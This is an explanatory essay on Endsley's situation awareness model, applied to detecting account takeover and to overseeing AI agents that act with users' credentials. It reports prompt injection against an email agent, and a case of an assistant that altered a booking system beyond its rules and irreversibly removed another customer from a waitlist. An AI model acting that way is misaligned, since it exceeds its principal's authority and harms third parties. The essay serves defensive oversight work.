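# Endsley's situation awareness model in account takeover detection and the oversight of AI agents

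## Accounts, tokens and delegated access

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, developed the best-known model of it in the 1980s with aircraft pilots in mind. The model has three parts: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean and projecting what happens next. *Got Ya!* (Pöhn and Lüken, 2025) applies the model to identity systems, the software that establishes who users are and what they may do. It does so because these systems' logs can show a successful login, but usually not whether the account's owner made it. AI agents make this problem worse, because a program using a person's access can leave the same traces as the person.

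### How an identity system lets someone in

An identity system has three jobs. Identification determines which account a request concerns, usually from a username or email address. Authentication checks the requester's claim to that account. Authorisation sets what the account may do once that check succeeds.

The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as proving possession and control of something tied to the account, such as a password or a hardware key. The person's ownership of the account is inferred from that possession, and the inference holds only while nobody else has the same password or key.

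A successful login opens a session, a continuing interaction between the person and the service, so that the person doesn't have to enter a password with every request. During the session, the person's browser holds a secret string and sends it with each request, and the service checks the string instead of the password. Some services ask for the password again before a payment or another serious step. Between these checks, the service assumes that the person is still present and still means to be logged in. NIST calls the checks reauthentication and gives their purpose as confirming both.

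Organisations that run many services prefer to check passwords in one place. A central server authenticates the person once and issues tokens, pieces of text that the other services accept instead of a password. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft NIST report, describes three kinds. An identity token carries facts about the user and the login. An access token lets its holder reach particular services or data for a limited time. A refresh token lets its holder get a new access token without another login when the old one expires.

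Anyone who holds a bearer token, a type of access token, can use it in any way that any other holder can, without having to prove anything else. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gives an example that is fifteen characters long and lasts 3,600 seconds. The software sends the token in the header of a request, after the word "Bearer".

*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) recommends tying each token to a second secret that the sender must also prove it holds, so that a copied token is useless on its own. This is a partial remedy, because the check confirms only that the software holds the right secret, not who or what is directing it.

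### The six steps of an OAuth grant

OAuth is the common protocol for letting an application act on a user's account without the user's password. Before OAuth, users gave applications their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the main text of the standard, lists the problems this caused. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and gained far wider access than it needed. The user could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application. A break-in at any of these applications exposed the password and all the data it protected.

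Hardt's example is a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The four parties are the customer, the printing service, the photo site, and an authorisation server that the photo site trusts. The steps are the same in the 2012 standard and the 2026 draft of its successor.

1. The printing service asks the customer for permission. In practice it usually sends the customer's browser to the authorisation server, which logs the customer in and can ask for consent.
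2. The printing service receives a grant, a short-lived credential that stands for the customer's approval.
3. The printing service takes the grant to the authorisation server and asks for an access token.
4. The authorisation server checks the grant and the identity of the printing service, and issues the token.
5. The printing service sends the token to the photo site with a request for the photos.
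6. The photo site checks the token and, if it is valid, hands over the photos.

The customer takes part only at the start. The last two steps can repeat until the token expires, and a refresh token can start them again without anyone present. Hardt and colleagues present this as a simplification, since the authorisation server applies the access rules once, when it creates the token, and the photo site then only has to validate the token. This is simpler, but each later request is evidence only that the customer once agreed to something, not of what the customer wants now.

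A token's scope limits what its holder may do. For example, it may allow reading photos but not deleting them. Scope typically specifies the kinds of access allowed, but not their purpose. A printing service with permission to read photos could therefore read all of them at three in the morning for purposes unrelated to printing and still pass every check.

### Account takeover

Account takeover is the use of a real account without its owner's permission. In a November 2025 public warning, *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support*, the FBI reported more than 5,100 complaints since January and losses of over $262 million, or roughly $51,000 per complaint. These figures cover only bank, payroll and health savings accounts, and only victims who complained to the FBI.

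The FBI describes phishing at greater length than any other route into an account. A thief poses as the bank by phone, by text message or on a copy of its website, and the account owner gives away the password and one-time code. Some thieves buy search advertisements so that the copy appears when people search for the real site. The thief then logs in to the real site with the stolen credentials, often changes the password to lock the owner out, and wires the money away.

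Thieves can break into an account without contacting its owner if the owner has reused a password. When one website leaks its users' passwords, thieves try the same login details on other sites. Pöhn and Lüken point out that this exposes employers to leaks from services they have never heard of, because employees register on outside sites with their work email address and sometimes their work password.

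A thief can also skip the login by stealing a session secret or an access token. Malicious software can copy one from a browser, and sometimes the thief can find one stored without protection. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on the security of AI agents, people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. One-time codes are little help against this kind of theft because they guard the login, which the thief skips.

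Some attackers forge tokens. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, intruders obtained the certificates organisations use to sign login statements and used them to forge statements that passed as genuine. In another case that Galluzzo and Regenscheid recount, foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to get into government email and took more than 60,000 messages from one agency. The credentials in such attacks pass every check the systems make. In many real incidents, Galluzzo and Regenscheid write, the only ways to detect the attack were monitoring account activity and reviewing logs.

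### AI agents with a person's access

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions, choosing each one as it goes. For example, it might read an inbox, query a database and send a report. The person or organisation it acts for is called its principal.

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, South (2025) distinguishes agents from older software by the instructions they receive. A conventional application acts on a click or a completed form, which is a fairly clear record of what the user meant. An agent may get a forwarded email thread with a line of instruction on top, or a scanned invoice and a voice message. It has to work out from these what its principal wants and how far its permission extends. The access token does not record how the agent interpreted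 them.

An agent can get access to a person's account through OAuth: the person consents, and the agent receives a token with a scope and an expiry date. Such a token is a delegated credential, meaning that the agent uses it to act on the person's behalf. NIST finds that people also take shortcuts. Some give the agent their password. Some give it a long-lived key because that is the fastest way to get a prototype running. Others run the agent on their own computer under their own user account, where it can do much of what they can do and acts under their name. An agent can also operate a web browser, clicking and typing as a person would, which bypasses the controls that govern requests between programs.

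As a result, according to South, agents often act indistinguishably from their users. Tokens that name both the person and the agent would help identify which of the two acted, but not why the agent did what it did, and an agent can go wrong in ways that a printing service cannot.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its principal had given them. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive both their instructions and the material they read as text. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA released joint guidance on agents with partner agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand (CISA, 2026). The version published by the Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that monitors someone's email. An attacker puts instructions in a phishing message, and the agent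 reads the message and downloads malicious software. The attacker needs no password or token because the attack uses the agent's own access.

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. This small case is useful because the agent was pursuing its assigned task, but by a method the user had not approved.

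### One log line, five explanations

Suppose an employee's account exports a company's customer list at 2 a.m. The log records the time, the account, the request and that the request succeeded. The employee also has an agent which, through one of the shortcuts above, works under the employee's own account. At least five things could have happened.

1. The employee exported the list, perhaps to finish a report before a morning meeting.
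2. A thief exported it with a stolen access token.
3. The employee's agent exported it, as the employee had asked the evening before.
4. The agent exported it because an email in the employee's inbox contained a prompt injection.
5. The agent exported it through its own misjudgement. The employee had asked for help in preparing a sales meeting, and the agent took a copy of the entire customer list to be a sensible first step.

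Every case produces the same log line and uses a valid credential. The thief's token works because a bearer token works for any holder. The agent's access is valid whether the idea of exporting the list came from the employee, a stranger's email or the agent itself. Narrowing the agent's scope would not distinguish its three cases either, because without the right to export, all three exports would have failed, including the one the employee wanted.

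Real logs often hold more than this one does, and a thief on an unfamiliar network may stand out. An agent running on the employee's own laptop, however, has the same device and network address as the employee. Somebody could ask the employee about the export in the morning, but the list would already be gone. If the employee knows nothing about it, the cause could still be a theft, a planted instruction or a mistake by the agent.

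The remedy depends on the cause. Against a thief, the company should cancel the tokens and lock the account. That is not enough against a prompt injection, because the email containing it is still in the inbox and other people's agents may have read a copy. An agent that misjudged its task needs tighter permissions or clearer instructions. If the employee wanted the export, the company should leave it alone, because employees will soon complain if they are locked out whenever they or their agents work late.

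All this falls to the overseer, the person responsible for noticing and stopping an agent's unwanted actions, who is sometimes a security analyst with thousands of accounts to watch and sometimes the employee. Here, "situation awareness" means the overseer's awareness, not an AI model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested, which is also called "situational awareness". A pilot's altimeter measures altitude, which is what the pilot needs to know, but a log line shows the overseer only that a valid credential arrived. Does a model made for pilots help an overseer tell the five cases apart?

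## How Endsley's three-level model works

Fighter pilots reportedly talked about situation awareness decades before anyone defined it. American crews back from Korea and Vietnam used the phrase for the skill they believed decided a dogfight, which was seeing an opponent's move and guessing the next one a fraction of a second before the opponent could do the same. By the early 1980s, aircraft designers needed a more exact definition. They were replacing dials with computer screens, and a designer who promised that a new screen would improve pilots' situation awareness had no agreed way to show that it did.

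Endsley, then at the aircraft maker Northrop, defined situation awareness in a short 1988 conference paper, *Design and Evaluation for Situation Awareness Enhancement*. The definition limits all three parts of the model, because people have to perceive and comprehend only the elements "within a volume of time and space" and project their status only into the near future. This keeps the demand reasonable, since a pilot has to know only about the aircraft that could matter in the next few minutes.

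Endsley's 1995 article, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, described the mental processes behind the three levels and the conditions that help or hinder them. A companion article in the same issue of the journal *Human Factors* covered how to measure situation awareness. The theory soon became the standard one. When Lee, Cassano-Pinche and Vicente reviewed thirty years of the journal, they found that the 1995 theory article had 50% more citations than any other paper.

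### Two aircraft on a crossing course

Suppose an air traffic controller is watching two aircraft on radar. Flight A is level at 33,000 feet. Flight B is at 37,000 feet and descending at 2,000 feet a minute. Their paths cross at a right angle. Each aircraft is sixteen nautical miles from the crossing point and covering eight miles a minute. The controller has to keep them at least five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

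Perception, or Level 1, means taking in the relevant elements and their current state. Here, the controller perceives the position, altitude and speed of the two aircraft, and that B is descending. A controller who got no further would know these facts but not whether anything was wrong.

Comprehension, or Level 2, means combining those facts and seeing how they bear on one's goals. B is heading towards A's altitude, which matters because the controller's job is to keep the two apart. Whether this is a problem depends on how far the controller has cleared B to descend. If B is cleared only to 34,000 feet, it will stop 1,000 feet above A and cross safely, but if it is cleared to 29,000 feet, it will pass through A's altitude. The two aircraft move identically in both cases for the first ninety seconds, and in the dangerous case they are too close about four seconds later.

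Projection, or Level 3, means predicting how the situation will develop. With a clearance to 29,000 feet, B will reach 33,000 feet in two minutes, just as both aircraft arrive at the crossing point. A controller who works this out early has time to turn one of them. In *Situation Awareness*, a commentary that strongly endorses the concept, Wickens (2015) singles out projection as important and difficult.

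The controller can tell the safe descent from the dangerous one because the clearance was recorded. The log line for the 2 a.m. export in the previous section has no accompanying record of what the employee had authorized anyone to do.

### Goals, attention and memory

An air traffic controller may have fifteen aircraft on the screen and can't study them all at once. In Endsley's theory, a person's goals largely determine what they pay attention to. A controller looks at altitudes and crossing tracks to keep aircraft apart, and at speeds and distances from the runway to get arrivals down on time. Endsley calls this goal-driven processing. In data-driven processing, something conspicuous, such as a flashing conflict warning, catches the person's attention and makes them reconsider which goal comes first. People have to alternate between the two to notice unexpected events and still get through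 routine work.

Working memory, which holds only a handful of items at a time, sets another limit. A trainee has to remember B's altitude, rate of descent and clearance while combining them with the same facts about A, with thirteen other aircraft to track. This is slow, and the trainee soon forgets something.

Experienced controllers work around the limit on working memory by using mental models, their stored understanding of how aircraft, pilots and procedures behave. A mental model is general knowledge built up over years, while awareness concerns these two flights at this moment. Someone who has seen hundreds of descents across another aircraft's path recognises the pattern at a glance and knows what is likely to happen and, often, what to do about it. Comprehension and projection then require very little working memory. Wickens also says that this difference between long-term and working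 memory needs discussion, and relates it to how fast a situation changes.

The same stored knowledge produces expectations, which save effort but also cause mistakes. Suppose the controller clears B to 34,000 feet, and the pilot mishears and reads back 33,000. A controller who expects to hear "34,000" may well hear it, even though the pilot's readback was perfectly audible.

People differ in how well they perceive, understand and anticipate events, partly because they differ in spatial ability and in skill at handling several tasks, so the same training and screen won't give everyone the same awareness. High workload and stress narrow attention, and long quiet periods make people less alert. It is hard to form an accurate mental model of a complicated system, and people monitoring an automated process may stop following it closely.

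### Knowing, deciding and acting

Endsley's theory treats awareness, decision and action as separate stages, with awareness informing the decision. A controller may, for example, see the conflict between A and B coming and still choose a turn that creates a second conflict. Another may choose the right turn but find the radio frequency busy. A third may notice nothing, and the conflict is avoided only because A's pilot happens to ask for a higher altitude in time. If "awareness" also covered decisions and actions, an airline or aviation authority could not tell from a bad outcome whether to improve the screens, the training or the radio.

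The distinction also applies to overseers. An analyst can be quite sure that a thief is using an account but have no authority to lock it, and a better display would not help.

Endsley also separates awareness, a state of knowledge, from the process of getting it, which she calls situation assessment. Two controllers can reach the same understanding of A and B in different ways, one by scanning the whole screen and the other by following up a hunch.

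Endsley argues in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that a person can move between the levels in either direction, although critics have often read them as a strict sequence because they are numbered. The levels are ascending in that somebody who projects well knows more than somebody who only perceives. The controller who already suspects a conflict goes back to check B's clearance, using a projection to decide what to look for. If the radar briefly loses B's altitude, the controller can use a mental model to estimate it from the last reading and the rate of descent.

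Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*, an introduction for people who work in industrial safety, describes the same interaction between the levels in control rooms. Operators choose which information to put on their panels, and when they can't find a figure or have no time to look, they rely on assumptions, past experience or a default value, which can introduce bias. This makes it harder to sort mistakes by level, because a guess that fills a gap in perception can feel just like a perceived fact.

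### A taxonomy of errors

Endsley nevertheless did sort mistakes by level. The taxonomy has ten main types of error, shown here with illustrations from the controller's screen.

| Level | Type of error | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Data not available | The radar feed drops B's altitude |
| Perception | Data hard to detect | B's label overlaps another aircraft's |
| Perception | Failure to monitor | The controller is busy with traffic elsewhere |
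| Perception | Misperception | The controller hears a wrong altitude as the expected one |
| Perception | Memory loss | The controller forgets having cleared B to 29,000 feet |
| Comprehension | Missing or incomplete mental model | A trainee sees both tracks but doesn't know the separation rule |
| Comprehension | Wrong mental model | The controller applies a neighbouring sector's procedures |
| Comprehension | Over-reliance on default values | The controller assumes B will stop at 34,000 feet, as flights on this route usually do |
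| Projection | Missing or incomplete mental model | The controller doesn't know how much the wind lower down will speed B up |
| Projection | Over-projection of a current trend | The controller assumes a steady descent, though B's pilot will slow it before levelling off |

The first two types are faults in the equipment or the display at least as much as in the person. For example, if an identity system's log does not record whether a person or an agent made a request, an analyst who can't tell which it was has made an error of the first type, "data not available", and concentrating harder would not have prevented it.

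Debra Jones and Endsley applied the taxonomy to aviation in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996). They found that 76.3% of the errors arose at perception, 20.3% at comprehension and 3.4% at projection. The most common type, at about 35% of all errors, was failure to monitor information that was available.

The incidents came from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential NASA scheme to which pilots, controllers and other aviation staff report things that went wrong. Reporting is voluntary, so the percentages describe errors that people noticed afterwards and chose to write up. An overlooked altitude is easy to recognise and describe later, whereas a poor projection that did no harm may leave nothing to report. The percentages therefore don't measure how often pilots project badly, and they aren't evidence that projection is easy.

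A medical study using the same taxonomy got quite different results. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) examined 200 consecutive eligible reports from a German system where hospital staff anonymously describe errors and near misses. Two experts read each report, identified the critical action or omission and judged whether poor awareness had led to it. They found awareness errors in 163 cases. Of all 200 cases, 38% had an error at the perception level, 31.5% at comprehension and 12% at projection.

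Excluding the 37 cases with no awareness error makes these figures comparable with the aviation ones. Perception then accounts for about 47% of the errors, comprehension for 39% and projection for 15%. Perception errors are still the most common, but by a much smaller margin than in aviation. Anaesthetists may have more trouble than pilots in interpreting what they see, or the two sets of coders may have classified similar errors differently.

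The coding rules make the second possibility hard to dismiss. When one error led to another, Schulz and colleagues counted only the most basic one. For example, if staff had not connected a blood oxygen monitor and so failed to realise that a patient's oxygen was low, they coded the case as a perception error. This rule is sensible for finding where the trouble began, but it hides some failures at the higher levels. The two experts also found the levels hard to tell apart. They agreed on whether there was an awareness error in 90% of cases, but on its level in only 67%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.69 for the first judgement and 0.48 for the second.

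One of their cases shows why. A nurse prepared a syringe of clear fluid and left it beside a label and an ampoule of remifentanil, a strong painkiller. The anaesthetist understood that the syringe was ready and connected it. The patient's heart rate and blood pressure rose, and deepening the anaesthesia did not help. Then the nurse came back and asked whether the anaesthetist had added the drug, because the syringe contained only saline. The experts classed this as a comprehension error, specifically over-reliance on a default value. But they also noted that the conversation had been unclear and that the anaesthetist either did not see the ampoule or did not draw the right conclusion from it, so the report could support a perception error nearly as well.

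The taxonomy is a good list of things to check after an incident. The percentages are much less reliable. Perception accounted for three quarters of the errors in a 1996 analysis of pilots' reports, but that doesn't justify spending the same share of a company's security budget on it.

### Measuring awareness by stopping the task

The people who code incident reports also know how each incident ended. Endsley's own measurement method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), avoids this problem by testing what people know before anything has gone wrong. While the participant performs a task in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the participant can't predict and blanks the screens. The participant answers questions about the situation, and the task then resumes. The experimenter scores the answers against the simulator's record.

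Suppose the experimenter freezes the crossing of A and B after thirty seconds. The controller has cleared B to 29,000 feet but believes the clearance was to 34,000.

| Level | Question | True answer | Controller's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How high is A? | 33,000 feet | 33,000 feet | 1 |
| Perception | How high is B? | 36,000 feet | 36,000 feet | 1 |
| Perception | Is B climbing, level or descending? | Descending | Descending | 1 |
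| Comprehension | Does B's clearance take it through A's altitude? | Yes | No | 0 |
| Projection | Which aircraft will be too close within two minutes if nobody acts? | A and B | None | 0 |

The total score is three out of five, but the scores by level are more informative. The controller answered all three perception questions correctly and missed the questions on comprehension and projection. Larger altitude readings would not help, but displaying each aircraft's clearance might. A real experiment would repeat this over many freezes and many controllers, since anyone can guess a yes-or-no answer.

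Freezing a task to ask people about it could change the task, and people might forget what they knew before they could answer. Endsley tested for both problems with pilots in simulated air combat. The freezes didn't measurably affect the pilots' performance, and the pilots could still answer five or six minutes after a freeze began. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, applied the method to air traffic controllers who watched recreations of real incidents instead of directing the traffic. Much like those controllers, an overseer reading an agent's log follows events that someone or something else is directing.

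It is far cheaper to ask people how aware they were. The best-known questionnaire of this kind is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which R. M. Taylor developed for aircrew. In its short form, people rate their understanding of the situation (U), the demand it made on their attention (D) and the attention they had to give (S). The score is

SA = U − (D − S)

The controller in the example might have found the session undemanding and rated understanding at 6, demand at 3 and supply at 5, all on seven-point scales. That gives 6 − (3 − 5) = 8. The score is good even though the controller is about to let two aircraft pass too close together, because people cannot rate what they don't know they have missed. In 1998 Endsley and three co-authors used both methods in the same experiment and found that the scores did not correlate. Self-rating is still useful because confidence affects what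 people do. For example, a controller checks the clearance only if they feel unsure.

No method of measuring situation awareness is generally accepted. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) report in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that new systems under test commonly have to maintain or improve situation awareness, but testers have no standard way to quantify it. As a result, measurement varies between programmes and is sometimes poor.

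SAGAT requires someone to know the right answers. That is easy in a simulator, which records B's exact altitude, but hard elsewhere. When someone reviews a suspicious export from a real account, no one may ever establish whether a thief, the employee or an agent was behind it, which leaves nothing to score the analyst's answers against. A company could stage an attack on test accounts and freeze the exercise, but this would measure awareness only of attacks the company had thought of.

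### Whether "lost awareness" explains anything

The psychologist John Flach warned of circular reasoning in the same 1995 issue that carried Endsley's theory. An investigator infers from a pilot's wrong action that the pilot lost situation awareness, then uses that loss to explain the action, which adds nothing to the original inference.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel broadened this criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They use "folk model" to mean an everyday notion that sounds scientific. Such a model replaces one broad label with another instead of breaking the problem into parts that can be examined. It is also very hard to refute, because almost any mishap can count as an instance of it. Their examples include complacency and loss of situation awareness. On this view, saying that a crew "lost awareness" of a mountain only restates the fact that they hit it.

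In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out the usual defence, which is that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance. Flight simulators supply a ground truth, such as the real position of the other aircraft, against which researchers can check a person's answers. They can then test whether those answers predict performance. If the answers never did, there would be good reason to doubt the concept.

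This answer works well for experiments with SAGAT. The controller in the example scores zero on comprehension at thirty seconds, a minute before the aircraft are too close, and the score would stand even if B's pilot noticed A and avoided it. Incident reports are a poor fit because nobody asked the pilot anything at the time. The aviation and anaesthesia studies both inferred what people knew from accounts of what went wrong. Their finer categories do help, since a hospital can check and change a label in small print but can't do the same with "lost awareness". Even with these categories, though, the studies still had to infer what people knew from the fact that something had gone wrong.

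This circular reasoning can do harm outside research. In 2013 a Canadian court convicted Karl Lilgert, the officer on watch when the ferry *Queen of the North* hit an island and sank, of criminal negligence causing the deaths of two passengers. Critics of the situation awareness concept argue that the prosecution succeeded by presenting awareness as a duty that Lilgert had failed to meet. A concept used in designing cockpit displays had become a standard for blaming operators. The employee whose agent exports the customer list could similarly be held responsible for not being aware of something the log never showed.

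### Whether awareness is something people have or something they do

Kip Smith and Peter Hancock, two other critics in the 1995 issue, defined situation awareness as "adaptive, externally directed consciousness". They thought it consisted in how a person keeps adjusting to a changing task, and that Endsley had left this out by treating it as what the person knows at one moment.

Flach's commentary *Situation Awareness* (2015) describes the disagreement in terms of two theories of signs. In a dyadic view, a person has a picture of the world in their head, and good awareness means that the picture matches the world. Flach holds that this view leads people to treat mind and matter as separate systems. A triadic view adds the demands that the situation places on the person, and treats the mind as a means of meeting them.

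Many controllers don't memorise altitudes because the screen always displays them. They may instead mark the two aircraft that need watching and look up the rest as needed. Under the dyadic standard, the altitudes they haven't memorised are gaps in their awareness, whereas the triadic standard treats using the screen as part of working well. SAGAT can penalise this habit because controllers must report altitudes after the screen is blanked. The psychologist Francis Durso and colleagues devised an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, which leaves the displays on and times the answers, so controllers who know where to look can answer quickly.

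Endsley replied in the 2015 article, which she wrote as Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, arguing that these and other critics had misunderstood the model. The 1995 diagram has a feedback loop, in which people act on the environment, see what changes and update what they know. Their goals direct their search for information, so they are not passive receivers. The model does not confine awareness to working memory, since awareness also relies heavily on mental models in long-term memory. Wickens agreed that the views Endsley listed as fallacies were mistaken.

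These replies refute the claim that the model is a one-way process from perception to decision, since the 1995 article includes the loop. They answer less of Smith and Hancock's objection, because the usual measurement still interrupts the loop to take a reading. A reading can show that a controller's knowledge was wrong at thirty seconds, but not how the controller would have corrected it.

Some of Endsley's critics hold that awareness can belong to a whole system of people and equipment. Endsley answers that a display or a report may contain data but is not aware of anything, and that information a decision maker doesn't know about is not situation awareness. Her narrower usage has a clear advantage for overseeing accounts and agents, because even if a log has recorded every step of a theft, nobody can stop the thief if no one has read it. The drawback is that a study of one analyst's knowledge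 can miss why the log never reached that analyst.

### The link to performance

If situation awareness matters, people who have more of it should generally perform better. Endsley reviewed the evidence in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, published online in 2019. She compared SAGAT with Durso's method and reported that both predicted performance.

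In 2020, Jonathan Bakdash and others objected to how Endsley had chosen the results. The analysis of performance included only positive, statistically significant correlations. Endsley justified this by arguing that not every measure of awareness is relevant to performance. That is true, since knowing an aircraft's call sign may not help a controller keep it apart from another aircraft. But Endsley used the correlations themselves to decide which measures were relevant, so a relevant measure that failed to predict performance could not count against the theory.

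In a made-up example, ten studies with twenty participants each find correlations between awareness and performance of 0.05, 0.10, 0.18, 0.24, 0.29, 0.33, 0.36, 0.42, 0.48 and 0.55. The average is 0.30. With twenty participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Only the last two do, and their average is about 0.52. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in performance associated with awareness, so counting only those two raises that share from 9% to about 27%. A fairer method is to decide which questions are relevant to the task before looking at the correlations, and then count the results for all of those questions.

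Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) then ran their own meta-analysis, covering ten measures of awareness and including nonsignificant results. The associations with performance were modest on average and varied widely between studies. They concluded that awareness is only part of what makes people perform well. A newer review, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), covered 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance.

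The dispute is therefore about how strong the link is, and the lower estimates look more trustworthy than Endsley's because they include the disappointing results. A moderate link also roughly fits the 1995 theory, in which success depends on decisions, skill and luck as well as awareness. But the theory doesn't specify how strong the link should be, so nearly any positive correlation is compatible with it, and only a correlation close to zero would refute it.

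For a company choosing tools for its overseers, how strongly awareness is linked to performance matters more than whether a link exists. With a new screen, analysts may score higher on every question about an account and still lock out the wrong people. The company has to test both what analysts know when the screen goes blank and how many staged thefts they stop.

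## What an identity system can observe

Engineers brought situation awareness into computer security in the late 1990s to improve intrusion detection, the automatic search of logs and network traffic for signs of an attack. Bass and Gruber argued in *A Glimpse into the Future of ID* (1999) that existing systems couldn't create the "situational knowledge" needed to protect a network, and that the next generation would do so by combining data.

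*Intrusion Detection Systems and Multisensor Data Fusion* (Bass, 2000) proposed detecting intrusions with data fusion, a technique military engineers already used to follow a battlefield by merging readings from several sensors. The software would combine network recordings, log files and user profiles. It would line up the records in time, group those with a common origin or target, and compare the groups with known attack patterns to judge how serious the threat was. In Bass's account, awareness comes from the grouping, which the software does. People would still have to make the more complex decisions.

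### From people to tools

Tyworth, Giacobe and colleagues (2013), in *A human-in-the-loop approach to understanding situation awareness in cyber defence analysis*, found that cyber defence researchers relied almost exclusively on Endsley's model, which describes a person's knowledge, but that most used parts of it to measure the "awareness" of software tools.

They gave two reasons. The first was that the standard model of data fusion also has numbered levels, and its first three (identifying objects, working out how they relate and assessing the threat) resemble perception, comprehension and projection. A program that completes the third step can therefore seem to have reached Level 3 even if nobody has read its output. The second was that much of this research was really about building new tools, and the researchers assumed, but seldom checked, that a better tool would make its user more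 aware.

Tyworth and colleagues also watched security analysts at work and interviewed others. It was not unusual for an analyst to judge some traffic suspicious, contact the network's administrators and learn that they had approved it. More sensors would not have helped, because nobody had told the analyst about the approval. The 2 a.m. export of the customer list poses the same problem.

Endsley also took part in a 2012 conference panel, *Perspectives on the Role of Cognition in Cyber Security*. There, McNeese, Cooke and colleagues complained that computer security was neglecting the people in the system, as other fields had. Endsley and Erik Connors accepted that analysts need software because there is too much data, arriving too fast, for people to handle. But they wanted designers to establish first which decisions the analysts have to make. Another panellist, Emilie Roth, observed that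 most tools did little more than list attempted intrusions with their types and sources. Such a list doesn't show analysts what the attacks affected.

Security differs from aviation in ways that lead researchers to focus on tools. Husák, Jirsík and Yang (2020), in *SoK*, a review of the field, point out that soldiers can check a sensor by looking for themselves, whereas analysts get all their information about a network through sensors, which an attacker may have deceived. Artman (2022) adds in *Reflections on Cyber Situation Awareness* that fighter pilots know roughly what their opponents can do. An analyst may not know at first that there is an opponent, and the opponent may be able to erase the evidence. These differences don't make the sensors aware, though, and Husák and colleagues attribute knowledge of the situation only to people.

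The literature grew quickly without establishing whether the tools worked. *Cyber situational awareness* (Brynielsson and Franke, 2014) reviewed 102 articles, most of which, according to Husák and colleagues, concerned the design of awareness systems and the detection and analysis of attacks. In 2020, *Gaps and opportunities in situational awareness for cybersecurity* (Gutzwiller, Dykstra and Payne) still called for researchers to find out what awareness means to the people doing the work, then measure it, and only then test whether it improves security.

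Some work on the human side has appeared since. *Cyber situation awareness during an emerging cyberthreat* (2025), a case study by Andreasson, Artman and colleagues, examines the difficulties that security staff in a large organisation have in developing awareness. Tests of the tools remain scarce. For *Designing for Cyber Situational Awareness* (2025), Salminen searched ten years of publications for shared displays of the security situation and found eight papers that described one in enough detail. Three offered only a concept or a list of requirements, and four offered a working prototype. One prototype had undergone a study, and none of the systems was in operational use. Salminen notes that armed forces may keep their own evaluations secret, in which case a company choosing a display can't use them.

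### Four layers of identity data

Pöhn and Lüken's *Got Ya!* came out of this tool-building tradition. The surveys they consulted mainly listed ways to watch networks. Pöhn and Lüken found no earlier approach that focused on identity systems, and they describe theirs as the first. Most of the paper is about perception, and it catalogues in four layers what an organisation could observe about its accounts and the people who use them.

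The internal identity management layer covers the organisation's own accounts, their permissions and the logs of their use. People, devices and applications all have identities in this layer. The logs are scattered across the identity system, databases, web servers and sometimes an app on the user's phone, so an analyst may need several of them to reconstruct a single login. Depending on its settings, a log may hold session identifiers, tokens, IP addresses (the network addresses that requests come from) and device fingerprints (technical details that help to tell one device from another).

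The external identity layer covers what happens to the same people elsewhere. Many organisations accept each other's logins, and each then sees only part of an attack. A university, for example, may see a researcher log in but not how the researcher's account is then used at a partner's computing centre. Employees may also reuse their work passwords elsewhere, so Pöhn and Lüken recommend services that check for leaked passwords. These services help only with leaks that somebody has discovered. The layer also includes what employees publish about their work on social media, because an attacker can use it to write a convincing message.

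The threat layer covers which accounts an attacker could exploit and through what weakness. Attackers may target ordinary users' accounts, service accounts (which programs use to log in) or the identity system itself. An attacker may go through all three, first phishing an employee, then exploiting a badly configured service account and finally taking control of the identity system. The intruders in the SolarWinds attack gained that control.

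The detection layer matches signs of attack to these targets. For ordinary users, the signs include the time of a login, the device and the IP address. For service accounts, Pöhn and Lüken suggest looking for unusual behaviour on the computer or network. The identity system is the hardest case, because an intruder with an administrator's account may do only what administrators normally do. Pöhn and Lüken propose decoy accounts (honeypots) but leave these to future work. A decoy has no owner, so nobody has to work out whether the owner logged in, but it catches only the intruders who try it.

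Pöhn and Lüken then group the sources of information by origin. The last column here applies each group to the 2 a.m. export.

| Group | Examples | What they could add about the export |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Log files, firewalls, antivirus software, intrusion detection, records of network traffic | Which device and address made the request |
| Organisational | Descriptions of roles, policies, records of accounts being opened and closed, network plans, reports from staff | Whether the employee's job involves exporting customer data |
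| External | Password leak services, warnings from emergency response teams, reports of software flaws | Whether the employee's password has leaked |

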